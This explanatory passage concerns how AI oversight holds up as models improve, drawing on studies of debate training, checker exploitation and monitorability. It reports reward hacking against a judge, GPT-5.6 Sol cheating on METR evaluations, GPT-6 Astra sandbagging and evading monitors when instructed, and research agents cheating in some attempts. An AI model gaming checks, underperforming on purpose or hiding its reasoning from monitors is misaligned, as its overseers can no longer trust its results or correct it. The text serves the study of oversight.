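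Other researchers cited the study in 2026, but there seems to be no published replication with newer models. One would be worth doing because the effect of greater ability varied by game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

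### When a system optimises against its check

A model can learn to exploit a check without intending to deceive. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that the checker has the usual invented rates, catching 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flagging 5% of right ones. Suppose also that one wrong answer in 20 is of a kind the checker never catches. As the developer trains the model to pass the check, each round makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often it passes.

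| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that pass | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 95% | 6% |
| 50 | 78% | 96% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 99% | 0% |

At first, training helps because it removes the ordinary errors. After that, nearly all the wrong answers are ones the checker can't catch. They gradually displace the right answers, because the checker rejects 5% of right answers but accepts these errors. A developer who sees only the share of answers that pass would think the model was still improving.

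Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in real training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. They used the true answers only to measure progress. The judge approved more and more solutions, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

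They then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more than the extra two points because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials it soon won almost every game, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its critiques, which left it less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that debate may work less well on tasks without a clear right answer, where judges would need it most.

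Models can also exploit a check while they are taking a test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

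| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

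The same problem could affect a buyer who chooses a model by its score on an automatic test. METR's scoring rules can only apply to cheating that METR detected, so undetected cheating counts as success.

### When the reasoning is harder to read

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

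Misbehavior can be hard to detect in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. Developers often monitor a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, published in September, says this works less well than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

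These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it does this unprompted. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned with its developers' intentions than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

But as with the invoice checker, fewer flags can also mean a lower catch rate. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra misbehaves less, including separate tests of whether it respects security limits. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to know how the monitor's catch rate had changed on unprompted misbehaviour.

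Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing without writing anything down. Several outside safety experts were more worried about later models, fearing that other companies would take the design further until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning.

The invoice company would lose little if that happened, as long as it checks results against its own records, because a three-way match doesn't depend on how the model reached its decision. A company that relies on the model's stated reasons, for example to judge whether a $400 fee was reasonable, would lose some of its evidence.

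### Evidence that checking improves too

Better models also make better checkers. McAleese and colleagues found that larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the most capable pairings they tested. They also cite earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics.

Checks can also let AI systems improve other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception, flattery and made-up claims. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

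1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote it up.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on test data.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on several tests and rejected it if its general abilities had got significantly worse.

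For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

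A smaller experiment comes closer to testing a weaker model's oversight of a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of ability. After about 60 hours, the best score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the gap in ability was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

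These results depend on checks that people chose and validated beforehand. Chen and colleagues say the findings may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure, and that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. The researchers also don't know whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks.

The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, since some cheating may have gone undetected. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, and a model may miss the same things in another copy's work that it misses in its own.
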